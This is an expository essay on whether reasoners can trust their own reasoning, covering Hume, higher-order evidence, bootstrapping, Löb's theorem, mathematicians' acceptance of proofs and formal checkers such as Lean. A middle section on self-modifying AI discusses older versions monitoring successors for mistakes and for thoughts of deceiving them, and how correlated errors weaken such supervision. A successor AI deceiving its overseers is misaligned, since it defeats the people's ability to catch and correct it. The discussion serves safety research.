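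The argument has had a poor reputation. One critic, quoted in *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, thought it among the worst ever to deceive a genius. The argument's recent defenders reject the usual objection that repeated reflection need not lower a probability. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, objects instead that reason does not oblige anyone to keep reflecting in this way. Millican does defend Hume on one point, explaining that for Hume a probability of zero means having no belief either way, rather than certainty that a claim is false. The regress therefore threatens to leave mathematicians with no opinion about their lemmas, not to persuade them that the lemmas are false. The arithmetic above answers that threat too, since 98 per cent is a definite opinion.

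Hume thought people would keep their beliefs despite doubts about their own reasoning, because nature compels them to judge as it compels them to breathe, and because after one or two rounds of reflection the mind is too strained for further doubts to have much effect. If so, people have practical self-trust whether or not they can justify it. This would explain why they keep reasoning, but would not show that their reasoning is reliable.

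### A pilot short of oxygen

Some doubts concern one particular piece of reasoning. They rest on what philosophers call *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is rather than about its subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a pilot, Aisha, who is calculating whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her instruments and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99, and she correctly concludes that they support having enough. Then she notices her altitude and realises that she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Pilots at this height get such calculations right only half the time.

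Christensen (2010) argues in *Higher-Order Evidence* that people in Aisha's position should become less confident, even though the altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. In one case, someone correctly solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that their coffee contained a drug. The drug makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, without noticing. The person's reasoning is a valid proof, and they may be among the other 20 per cent, but it would be unreasonable to bet heavily on the answer. If the answer were a drug dose for a critically ill patient, the person would have a duty to get someone else to check it.

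Christensen argues that the person can't dismiss the worry by saying "My answer is right, so the drug can't have affected me," because people whose answers were absurd could say the same thing with the same conviction. The person therefore has to set their original reasons aside, at least in part, even though those reasons are conclusive. A friend who drank no coffee can look at the same puzzle and stay certain. Cases like this also violate credal reflection, since I can foresee today that tomorrow I ought to doubt a conclusion that tomorrow's evidence will support. Christensen admits that something is lost when a person backs away from an answer that follows from what they know, but he thinks even a flawless reasoner would have to do so if misleading evidence suggested that they were impaired.

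Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that this position leads to trouble. If p and "if p then q" are both known, a correct rule tells the person to infer q, and the drug does not make the rule incorrect. If another correct rule tells them to suspend judgement, the rules conflict. Lasonen-Aarnio examines three ways out and is satisfied with none:

- **One master rule could cover every possible situation.** It would be too complicated to guide anyone, and it would have to be immune to the doubts that defeat ordinary rules.
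- **The person might do something irrational whatever they believe.** But then it is hard to explain why they ought to become less confident, as Christensen holds.
- **Some rules could outrank others.** But evidence can cast doubt on the ranking, so the ranking needs a further rule to defend it, and so on without end.

Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when the person has strong evidence that it isn't. On this view, Aisha may rationally believe that she has enough fuel. But Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that people who ignore such warnings are unreasonable, because ignoring them is a bad habit for anyone who wants to believe the truth.

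Critics find the resulting state of mind odd, because Aisha would believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence probably does not support this. Sophie Horowitz, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, points out that Aisha could repeat this on many flights, count each conclusion as a success, and infer from this record that she is never impaired. In *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, Conee defends lowering confidence and argues that one of Lasonen-Aarnio's supporting arguments depends on an unjustifiable assumption.

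Christensen's side also has a problem. If evidence of error should weaken any belief, it can weaken belief in that very principle. Adam Elga proposes exempting the principle from doubt. Christensen thinks a person should keep following it even while doubting it. Either way, the person keeps relying on a rule even when evidence counts against it.

The two sides disagree mainly about what to call rational, and less about how to build a reliable reasoner. Of a hundred pilots in Aisha's position, about fifty have made a mistake, and none of the hundred can tell from their own thinking whether they have. A habit of staying 99 per cent confident would be disastrous for the group, even though it would serve the fifty who reasoned correctly. Lasonen-Aarnio can accept this as a point about good habits. The parent in the tiling model has no habit of doubting its own reasoning. It acts when it finds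 a proof, and evidence that its proof checker is faulty makes no difference unless its designers add a rule for that.

### A billion changes or ten

A small chance of error matters more when an agent makes many decisions and a single mistake could be permanent. This is why Yudkowsky and Fallenstein want something close to proof for an agent that rewrites itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explains that the aim is to avoid adding a significant new and independent risk of catastrophe with every change, not to achieve absolute safety. Testing a change on a sample of problems adds such a risk each time, while proving it safe does not if the proof's axioms are true.

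If an agent makes n changes and each has an independent chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of changes | Risk per change | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | about 63% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | about 1% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | about 10% |
| 50 | 1 in 1,000 | about 5% |

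The first row is another case of the preface paradox, with one failure on average and about a 0.37 chance of none. Human reasoners can therefore achieve the reliability needed for ten changes by ordinary means, but not the reliability needed for a billion.

Christiano argues in the Arbital essay that "tens" is the better figure. Ten successive improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then its ability to design AI has made the original work obsolete. Developers can collect small changes into batches of that size and test each batch before using it, which Christiano estimates would slow progress by less than a quarter. Earlier versions can also monitor their successors. Christiano thinks the most worrying kind of bug, which subtly changes a program's goal while leaving it behaving almost exactly as intended, is much easier to avoid than bugs in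 general.

The two ways of counting can describe the same process. Suppose each of ten batches contains 100 million small edits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. That is a billion edits with a risk of about 1 in 100 billion each, so the second and third rows of the table agree. Counting the process as a billion edits does not make it more dangerous, so the important question is whether anyone has good grounds for the risk they assign to an edit or a batch.

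Tests can supply such grounds for a batch, but hardly for a single edit. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 independent trials would have no failures only about 5 per cent of the time, so 3,000 successes are good evidence that the rate is lower. Similar evidence for a rate below 1 in a billion would take 3 billion trials. In both cases the trials have to resemble the situations the agent will face.

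Replying to Christiano in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein considered ten or twenty successive improvements of 30 per cent each, which would make an agent about 13 or 190 times as efficient. The agent would need a clean design that its makers understand. Each old version would keep running and check its successor's reasoning for mistakes and for thoughts of deceiving its predecessor. If it found any, people could shut the successor down and repair it. Fallenstein thought this had a good chance of working if someone could build a suitable first agent, but did not think it reliable enough for an entire "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement speeds up the next and whose success rate nobody can measure through repeated trials.

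These sums all assume that errors are independent, but Christiano points out that the failures of related changes are highly correlated. If the same hidden flaw would ruin either all of the changes or none, the chance of at least one disaster is the same as for a single change. A billion changes at 1 in a billion each would then carry a total risk of 1 in a billion, not 63 per cent. Real cases fall in between. In the preface case, if the author's 1,000 claims are either all true or all false, the chance that the book is free of errors is likewise the same as for a single claim, 0.999.

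But checking is less effective when the supervisors' errors are correlated. If three supervisors each miss one dangerous bug in ten, all three will miss the same bug once in 1,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they always miss the same bugs. Christiano thinks an unexpected situation is unlikely to defeat several supervisory systems at once. So the optimistic case needs errors that are correlated from one change to the next but not from one supervisor to another. An old version shares much of its code and ways of reasoning with the successor it inspects, so it may well overlook the mistakes it passed on.

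Formal proof is the extreme case of correlated error. If the axioms are true and the definition of "safe" is right, every change with a valid proof is safe, so the agent takes on its doubt about the axioms and the definition once instead of a billion times. But that doubt can be far larger than 1 in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the definition leaves out something important, and that one in ten such omissions would be disastrous. The risk of disaster is then 1 in 10,000, and further proofs from the same definition don't reduce it.

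## Whether a reasoner can check its own reliability

An agent that tests its changes against a faulty definition of "safe" will keep finding that they pass. People may be in a similar position when they use their own reasoning to judge their own reasoning. The argument from human self-trust requires that trust to be warranted, not just common, since people also trust unreliable sources such as horoscopes. The obvious evidence that it is warranted would be a record of mostly true conclusions, but people have to use their reasoning again to establish that record.

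### The circle in a track record

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, worked through this difficulty for sense perception. The simplest argument that perception is reliable counts how many past beliefs were true:

1. On Monday, someone believed from sight that a goldfinch was outside the kitchen window, and there was one.
2. On Tuesday, someone else believed from sight that there was a tree ahead, and there was one.
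3. In a large sample of such beliefs, 97 per cent were true.
4. So perception is reliable.

Arguments that perception is reliable themselves rely on perception. To confirm that someone who reported a goldfinch was right, somebody has to look, either at the bird or at a photograph of it. Arguing that predictions based on perception come true also relies on perception, because somebody has to observe that they do. The conclusion that perception is reliable is not among the premises of these arguments, but anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on perception. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*, and he thinks it plausible that memory and reasoning are in the same position. For example, a mathematician who rechecks a hundred old lemmas and finds 97 of them correct has used mathematical reasoning to find that out.

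Alston nevertheless defends such arguments. Suppose that seeing a goldfinch, with no reason for doubt, justifies believing it is there, even for someone with no prior grounds for thinking perception reliable. Then the person is justified in accepting each premise, and the premises support the conclusion. The argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, but it can lead someone who relies on perception in practice to believe explicitly that it is reliable. Applied to reasoning, it would turn practical self-trust into a stated belief that one's conclusions are mostly true, which still falls short of asserted self-trust.

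Alston later acknowledged a drawback of this defence, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes. If gazing into a crystal ball is reliable, a crystal gazer can use the same argument to justify believing that it is. The argument works only for sources that are reliable, but people wanted it to find out which sources are reliable.

### A gauge that confirms itself

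Jonathan Vogel published an example in 2000 that makes the defence look worse. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it is reliable. Every day she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right today.

After many days of varied readings, Roxanne concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. If a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produces it, each of her steps seems legitimate, yet hardly anyone thinks she has learned anything about the gauge. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* uses a variant to show that the fault doesn't lie in generalising from a sample. If Roxanne knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, a single reading would let her "deduce" that it was always right.

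Bayes' rule shows why Roxanne's procedure gives her no evidence that the gauge is reliable. Under the rule, evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose Roxanne's initial credence that the gauge is reliable is 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1. Her procedure is certain to end in "the gauge is right today" whether the gauge is reliable or broken. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, even after a thousand days, so her credence should stay at 50 per cent.

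A dipstick would give her real evidence. Suppose the gauge has five marks, a reliable gauge agrees with the dipstick 95 per cent of the time, and a broken one points at random and so agrees 20 per cent of the time. One agreement multiplies the odds that the gauge is reliable by 4.75, which raises her confidence from 50 to about 83 per cent, and a second raises it to about 96. Agreement can raise her confidence only because a disagreement would have lowered it, to about 6 per cent if it had come first.

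Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, reaches the same diagnosis from the rule of conditionalising on evidence. Roxanne observes only a series of readings during the week. Her credence on Saturday that the gauge is reliable should therefore equal her Sunday credence that it is reliable, conditional on those readings. Her beliefs about the tank add no further evidence, because she based them on the readings. The readings could bear on the gauge's reliability in another way, for instance if it still showed "full" after 500 miles. Titelbaum rules this out by having Roxanne's brother drive the car or add fuel at unpredictable times.

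Titelbaum calls an inquiry like Roxanne's a *no-lose investigation* because she knows beforehand that it may support her conclusion but cannot undermine it. In another of Titelbaum's examples, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of seduction if he is one and to invent convincing stories if he isn't. The king will hear similar stories either way, so it would be absurd for him to conclude from them that the jester is a ladies' man.

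Vogel had considered a possible counterexample. The process by which I judge whether I am conscious could never lead me to conclude that I am not, yet it seems perfectly reliable. Titelbaum replies that anyone who starts such an inquiry is already justified in believing that they are conscious, so they gain nothing from it. That seems right, but it means that a check that cannot fail is harmless only when the checker is already justified in believing the result.

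Asking a source whether it is reliable provides little evidence that it is. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, imagines a visitor to an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer every question incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. The visitor asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" Knights and knaves all say yes, and so do half the fools. If the three types are equally likely, a yes raises the probability that the islander is a knight from 33 per cent to 40, and only because some fools would have said no. If the visitor instead asks a question whose answer they already know, such as whether 7 is prime, a yes raises the probability to 67 per cent, because every knave would have said no.

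### Knowledge that comes too easily

Roxanne could not make her mistake if people had to know that a gauge was reliable before they could learn anything from it. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that theories without this requirement face *the problem of easy knowledge*. Suppose I can know that a wall is red just by looking at it. If it is red, it is not a white wall under red light. So I seem able to rule out trick lighting without checking the lamps.

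But the requirement is hard to satisfy for every source at once. To know that a source is reliable, a reasoner must know that some of its results are true. Knowing that requires either the same source or another one already known to be reliable. A reasoner has only a few sources, and so soon has to reuse one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this with an ancient sceptical puzzle, the problem of the criterion. Roxanne can meet Cohen's requirement by using a dipstick, but people have no independent way to check reasoning as a whole, because they would have to reason about the result of any check.

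Michael Bergmann tried to separate harmless circular arguments from harmful ones by asking whether the reasoner has doubts. In his view, someone who suspects that their colour vision is faulty loses their justification for beliefs about colour and cannot restore it with more such beliefs, but someone with no such suspicion may use a circular argument. His claim about people with doubts fits the case of the drugged puzzle-solver, who cannot dismiss the drug by pointing to their answer. His claim about people without doubts is less convincing, because Roxanne doesn't doubt her gauge either, yet she knows nothing about its reliability and its readings leave her as ignorant as before.

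### Trust that needs no argument

Other philosophers hold that basic trust in our faculties is legitimate before anyone argues for it. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid thought that using reason to show that reason is reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest. He instead counted the reliability of our faculties among the first principles that we know directly through common sense. However, this makes common sense a faculty too, and presumably we must use common sense to judge that it is reliable.

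Tyler Burge argued in the 1990s that people are *entitled* to rely on memory, and on what others tell them, unless they have reason not to. A mathematician on the last page of a long proof depends on remembering that the first page was correct. Burge gives a good description of how people work through such a proof when he says that memory keeps the earlier steps available without adding a premise that memory is reliable.

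Crispin Wright gives a different reason for entitlement. Every inquiry takes something for granted, so a person who refused to take anything for granted could not inquire. Wright concludes that we have an unearned warrant to accept that our most basic sources are reliable. This stops the regress, but Duncan Pritchard objects that it seems to show only that trusting the sources is practical. A lost hiker with only one map has a good practical reason to follow it, even though it may be wrong.

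This exposes an ambiguity in the premise that human self-trust is warranted. "Warranted" could mean that people do nothing unreasonable in relying on their reasoning. Entitlement supports the premise in that sense, but leaves open how often people are right. The parent in the tiling model needs more, since it wants successors that will achieve the goal. "Warranted" could also mean that human reasoning is reliable. The premise could then be true even if people can't prove their own reliability to themselves, just as the gauge was reliable before Roxanne read it. But anyone making the argument needs evidence that people are reliable, which entitlement does not provide.

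### From oneself to others

A mathematician also relies on colleagues. Richard Foley argued in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001) that self-trust commits a person to some trust in others. My opinions come largely from other people, whose faculties and surroundings are broadly like mine, so if I trust my own opinions without a guarantee, I would be inconsistent to give theirs no weight. Linda Zagzebski argued similarly in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that if I trust myself because I try conscientiously to reach the truth, I should trust others who do the same.

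The argument extends my trust in myself to people who resemble me, but it doesn't justify that self-trust, since if I am unreliable, they probably are too. It also supports only a presumption in favor of other people's opinions. Foley thought that this presumption normally lapses when another person's opinion conflicts with mine, because it came from my trust in myself. Zagzebski gives my own opinion no such priority, and her view is more useful for checking because a colleague's opinion can correct mine only if it still counts when we disagree.

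By Foley's reasoning, the parent can presume that it should rely on the copy's proofs, because it relies on its own and the copy proves things in the same way. But the parent needs a proof that the copy is sound, and their similarity doesn't provide one because the parent can't prove that it is sound itself.

### Checks that could have failed

A test can assume what it tests and still be informative. Suppose a chemist wants to test the law that a gas's pressure times its volume equals a constant times its temperature. The chemist assumes the law to calculate the constant from one set of measurements, then does the same with another set. If the law is false, the two constants will probably differ. Unlike Roxanne's test, the chemist's could have produced a bad result. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) draws on an older discussion in the philosophy of science to argue that a general ban on reasoning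 like Roxanne's is unwarranted, and that modest restrictions are enough to exclude hers.

People can use reasoning to test their own reasoning. Someone who adds a column of figures from the top and then from the bottom is using arithmetic to check arithmetic, but a slip will probably make the totals differ. Self-checking is poor at finding a misconception that affects every attempt, because the results may still agree. Alvin Goldman made this point about vision. We would keep running into contradictions if our eyes misled us at random, but everything might fit together if they misled us systematically.

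The table uses invented figures for a mathematician who is 50 per cent confident of a lemma.

| Check | Chance of passing if the lemma is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Credence after a pass | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noting that one still feels sure, when one always would | 100% | 100% | 50% | cannot fail |
| Rereading the proof the same evening | 98% | 80% | 55% | 9% |
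| Asking a colleague to look for objections | 90% | 40% | 69% | 14% |
| Recalculating by another method | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

Most of the difference comes from the third column. A colleague from the same school may share the mathematician's blind spots, which raises the figure in that column and makes the colleague's approval weaker evidence.

This helps in assessing Christiano's claim that people trust themselves because they have observed their own trustworthiness. Some of what people count as observation is like Roxanne's logbook. A mathematician who remembers a hundred lemmas as correct because each seemed correct at the time has no evidence of reliability. Even a record of real checks overstates reliability when the checks miss errors. If ten of the hundred lemmas were false and checking found six, the record would show six errors and count the other four as successes.

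Imperfect checkers can still estimate how many errors they have missed. Suppose two colleagues read the same long paper separately. One finds six errors and the other finds five, three of which the first also found. The first reader therefore caught three-fifths of the errors that the second found. If the first reader caught the same share of all the errors, the paper contains about ten. Together they found eight, so about two remain. This assumes that the readers miss errors independently. If both tend to miss the same errors, the estimate will be too low.

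In the Arbital essay, Christiano offers a better source of evidence than memory, namely correct predictions. An effective reasoner provisionally accepts whatever patterns of reasoning lead to them, and Christiano thinks these can include the laws of arithmetic as well as the laws of nature. A carpenter who calculates the length of a brace and finds that it fits has tested some geometry, because a wrong calculation could have made the brace too short. Millions of such cases are strong evidence that people calculate well, but they don't show that people reason equally well about infinite sets, where there is no similar physical test.

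The record also can't be the whole source of self-trust. To learn from the brace, the carpenter must trust their eyes, remember the prediction and reason that a good fit counts in favour of the method. Christiano's account explains well why people trust themselves more in some subjects than in others, but it needs something like Burge's or Wright's entitlement for the trust they had before there was any record. The evidence from a record also comes in degrees, since no number of successes shows that every future conclusion will be true.

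### Two limits on self-certification

Circularity and the incompleteness theorems are separate limits that differ in what they forbid and whom they affect. A LessWrong post, also called *Epistemic Circularity*, treats them as one by identifying epistemic circularity with the claim that no way of knowing can be both complete and consistent.

By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory of ordinary strength can prove its own soundness. If a theory of that strength proved its own consistency, the proof would show that the theory is inconsistent, because all inconsistent theories have such a proof and no consistent theory of that strength does.

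Some theories can prove their own consistency, but a circular proof is worthless as evidence. Willard's weak theories are consistent, and they can prove it because each has an axiom asserting its own consistency. Anyone could add such an axiom to an inconsistent theory, so its presence doesn't distinguish consistent theories from inconsistent ones. People believe Willard's theories are consistent because of his proof, which uses mathematics from outside them.

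Using a stronger theory can avoid Löb's theorem but still leave the argument circular. PA plus its soundness schema proves that PA is sound, but it contains every axiom of PA, so anyone who doubts PA has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger theory. Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that PA is consistent is a more independent check. It needs only a weak theory of arithmetic and a restricted form of induction along a long ordering of ordinals. It doesn't assume all of PA's induction axioms, although it does assume something PA cannot prove.

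Circularity also affects reasoners to which Löb's theorem does not apply, such as people with no fixed theory and agents that trust themselves only to a degree. An agent that avoided the Löbian obstacle could approve its successors, but its approval would not be evidence that they were safe. Its designers could get some evidence by testing it on problems they had already solved by other means.

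## How mathematicians come to accept proofs they have not checked

Nearly every research paper in mathematics uses theorems that other people proved. Mathematicians could in principle check those theorems by reading the proofs, but few have time to check every one they use, and many lack the training to check those outside their own field. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". The argument from human self-trust starts partly from people's trust in their colleagues, so it matters what that trust consists of.

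### What mathematicians report

In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), Weber and Mejía-Ramos interviewed nine mathematicians about reading published proofs. One said she could not use a theorem until she had followed its proof, even if somebody she respected immensely believed it. Another assumed that any proof in a journal was correct.

Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014) followed this up by surveying 118 mathematicians in leading American departments. *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, 2014) reports the answers in the table, along with those of 54 mathematicians who had refereed papers. Each statement began "it is not uncommon for me to". Where the percentages don't add up to 100, the remaining respondents were neutral.

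| It is not uncommon for me to... | Who answered | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| believe a proof is correct because a journal published it | 118 mathematicians | 72% | 12% |
| be more confident in a proof because the journal is good | 118 mathematicians | 67% | 17% |
| be very confident in a published proof because I trust its author | 118 mathematicians | 83% | 7% |
| be very confident in a proof I am refereeing because I trust its author | 54 referees | 39% | 41% |
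| test a doubtful step on one or more examples, then read on | 54 referees | 43% | 28% |

Referees were about half as likely as readers to trust the author. This makes sense because referees know they are responsible for checking the proof, while readers assume somebody has already checked it.

Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians' criteria for accepting theorems and proofs*, warn that the 2014 sample may have been unusually trusting, because only 28 per cent were faculty members and more than half had never refereed a paper. They surveyed 243 people who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious research institute in Germany. On average, these mathematicians agreed strongly that they accept a theorem after checking its proof step by step. They agreed only moderately that they accept one after a partial check or because many others have checked the proof, and they agreed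 least that they accept one because it was published in a refereed journal. Full professors relied on journals less than postdocs did. A minority said they accept a theorem only after checking the proof step by step themselves. The rest split about evenly between those who relied more on their own partial checks and those who relied more on journal publication.

But people can be wrong about their own habits. In the 2014 survey, 92 per cent said that they often skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it closely. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, tracked the eye movements of mathematicians reading research papers and found no evidence of skimming.

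### What they do with an argument in front of them

Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short argument for the standard result that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c. The argument involved swapping the order of a limit and an integral, which can give wrong answers in general. The swap is valid in this case, but the argument included no justification for it.

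Twenty-nine of the mathematicians called the argument valid and 80 called it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17 per cent of the pure mathematicians. People who rejected it were more confident in their verdict than people who accepted it.

The 29 might have missed the swap, so the researchers told everyone that a mathematician had criticised the argument for this. More than 80 per cent of both groups thought the criticism reasonable, but 24 of the 29 said that it did not make the argument invalid, even though they now knew what the argument left out.

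Mathematicians' judgments of a single argument with an awkward gap probably exaggerate how much they disagree about proofs in general. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they were aware that colleagues might judge these differently.

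Readers sometimes fill the gaps in a proof with outlines or examples instead of proofs. In a 2008 study, Weber watched eight mathematicians judge short arguments and counted 77 times when one of them was unsure of a step. The mathematician wrote out a proof of the step in 15 of these cases, only outlined how a proof might go in 33, and tried one or a few examples in 19.

The author's name can also affect a judgement. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos asked 190 mathematicians to rate how persuasive an argument was, from 0 to 100. The half who were told that it came from a textbook by J. E. Littlewood, a famous English mathematician, rated it 17 points higher on average. The argument was not a proof, though, and the effect vanished with deductive proofs, perhaps because those proofs were simple. But the nine mathematicians interviewed for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of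 proof* judged identical arguments differently depending on whether the supposed author was a colleague or an undergraduate. This can be reasonable, because a colleague who omits a step probably thought it was routine, whereas a student may not have noticed that it was needed.

### What referees check

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024), Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected about 100 referees' reports. Most journals ask only one referee to check a paper's proofs. The interviewees said this takes them eight to ten hours on average, though one remembered doing nothing else for six weeks.

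Most referees don't read every line. They work out the overall plan and then concentrate on the steps where they would expect an attempt to fail, often because they have tried the problem themselves. They also compare the paper with what they already know, and read more closely if the theorem seems too strong or the method seems too weak to prove it. They pay less attention to plausible passages. One referee thought the first part of a 34-page paper was excellent and "simply believed the second part".

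Referees seldom find an outright error. More often they cannot see how one line follows from another, and the author has to supply the missing reasoning. Usually the author can, but sometimes the attempt reveals a serious mistake. Occasionally neither side can convince the other. One editor could not get anyone to comment on a paper, and learned at a party that this was because the specialists doubted the result but had not yet found a mistake.

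The editors nevertheless valued refereeing, which in one interviewee's words "adds a bit of certainty". Many also said there were too many papers and too few referees. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), strain on reviewing was one of the three concerns respondents shared most widely, whatever they thought of AI.

### What adds confidence after publication

Mathematicians find most serious errors when they use a theorem. If they derive something they know to be wrong from a false lemma, they go back to look for the mistake. According to Greiffenhagen's interviewees, the person who does this is often the lemma's own author. A theorem that many people have used for thirty years has therefore passed many tests that an unused theorem of the same age has not.

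Lectures and seminars let experts object in person, but they are a weaker test than careful reading. Nick Katz attended a course of lectures by Andrew Wiles on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and missed a serious gap in the argument. Katz found the gap later, when he was refereeing the manuscript and emailing Wiles questions about it.

A mistake in one proof does not carry over to an independent proof. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a long computer calculation in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and another team produced a simpler computer proof in 1997. Experts can also reconstruct a hard-to-read proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Mathematicians accepted it after several teams checked his arguments and wrote long accounts that filled in the details.

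### The classification of finite simple groups

For about twenty years, mathematicians trusted the classification theorem for finite simple groups while part of its proof was missing. A group is, roughly, a system of symmetries. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as every whole number breaks down into primes. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of three kinds that form infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

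About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof of the classification of finite simple groups over several decades. It is scattered across hundreds of papers and books, and a complete version might run to more than 10,000 pages. Specialists announced in 1983 that it was finished, but nobody had dealt fully with one class, the *quasithin* groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap in 2004 with two volumes, which *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) puts at 1,221 pages. According to *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later repaired another omission.

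Some mathematicians knew about the gap. In *Responses to “Theoretical Mathematics”* (1994), a collection of replies to an essay on rigour, one contributor asked whether any expert claimed to have read and verified the whole proof, and whether someone should announce publicly that it was incomplete. But a mathematician in another field who cited the theorem in 1990 could easily not have known about the gap.

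That mathematician was right about the theorem but wrong about the proof. Many people had looked for further simple groups, and nobody had found one since the 1970s. This was good evidence that the list was complete, as the theorem states, but it could not show that the published argument covered every case.

The specialists still do not claim that the proof is perfect. Weber and colleagues cite Aschbacher's view that the full proof certainly contains undetected errors but that the theorem is nevertheless proved. This is a large-scale example of the preface paradox. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, explain that the specialists believe the remaining errors are "fixable", meaning that experts could easily correct them without substantial new mathematics. That is plausible for most errors, but it can be wrong, as in the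 quasithin case, where the repair took more than a thousand pages.

A group of mathematicians is writing a second proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is shorter and better organised than the first but already fills many volumes. Nie and colleagues have used AI to turn major parts of the literature into more than 994,000 lines of code that the proof checker Lean accepts. The code covers several of the main theorems, including the Odd Order Theorem, whose 255-page proof set off the classification effort, but it doesn't yet cover the whole classification.

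### The Kepler conjecture and Flyspeck

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a complete proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges (about 74 per cent). The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer calculations, and its referees could not check all of it.

Hiroki Fukui, a psychiatrist who has also tried to prove theorems with Lean, tells the story in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of how mathematicians accept proofs. A panel of referees worked on the proof for years for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals. They reportedly ended up 99 per cent certain but could not check all the calculations. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with their caveat.

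The referees who were 99 per cent certain had probably done more work than most referees who approve a paper without qualification. An ordinary paper gets one referee for a day or two, and nobody publishes a caveat about the pages that referee took on trust.

In 2003, while the review was stalled, Hales launched the Flyspeck project to write out the entire proof, including the calculations, in a form that a computer could check. The team finished in August 2014, after writing some 500,000 lines over about 20 person-years, and published an account in 2017.

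### How a small proof checker works

An ordinary proof leaves out steps that experts can supply. A formal proof includes all of them, so a program, called the *kernel* in systems such as Lean, can check each one against a fixed list of rules. Mathematicians avoid writing every step by hand by giving instructions such as "simplify this expression" to other programs, called tactics, which work out the details.

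The tactics may be complicated and full of bugs, but a correct kernel will reject any false step they produce, because it checks the finished proof. For example, a Lean proof that 3 is odd consists of a number k and a proof that 2k + 1 = 3. *Lean*, a talk by the system's creator, Leonardo de Moura, shows the kernel accepting k = 1 and rejecting k = 2, since 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

HOL Light, the main system used in Flyspeck, enforces the same discipline differently. It stores theorems as a type of data that only a few basic kernel functions can create. A tactic can search for a proof by any method, but it can obtain a theorem only by calling those functions.

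People still have to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it. They can reduce the risk of error by running the proof through several kernels that different people wrote. Volunteers did this within a day of the release of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, before anyone had written the argument out for human readers. Fukui says that two of the checkers they used come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, but something has to check those proofs as well.

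People also have to trust that Lean's axioms are consistent, which a proof from those same axioms could not establish.

Finally, people have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, including the zeta function at s = 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. An early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis depended on the value Lean assigned there. If that value had been zero, the hypothesis as stated would have been trivially false. Two mathematicians proved that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point. The kernel could not have detected the problem, because the statement was logically well formed.

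Students who used *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates ordinary proofs into Lean, seem to have understood that verifying the Lean version supports the original proof only if the two match. When they doubted a proof and the system marked all of it as verified, their confidence rose only as they went through the steps and saw that the formal version of each one matched what they had meant.

Mathematicians sometimes use a computer proof checker because they doubt their own work. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the most admired mathematicians of his generation, asked volunteers to verify a central theorem of his that he was not sure of. They finished checking it with the proof checker Lean in July 2022.

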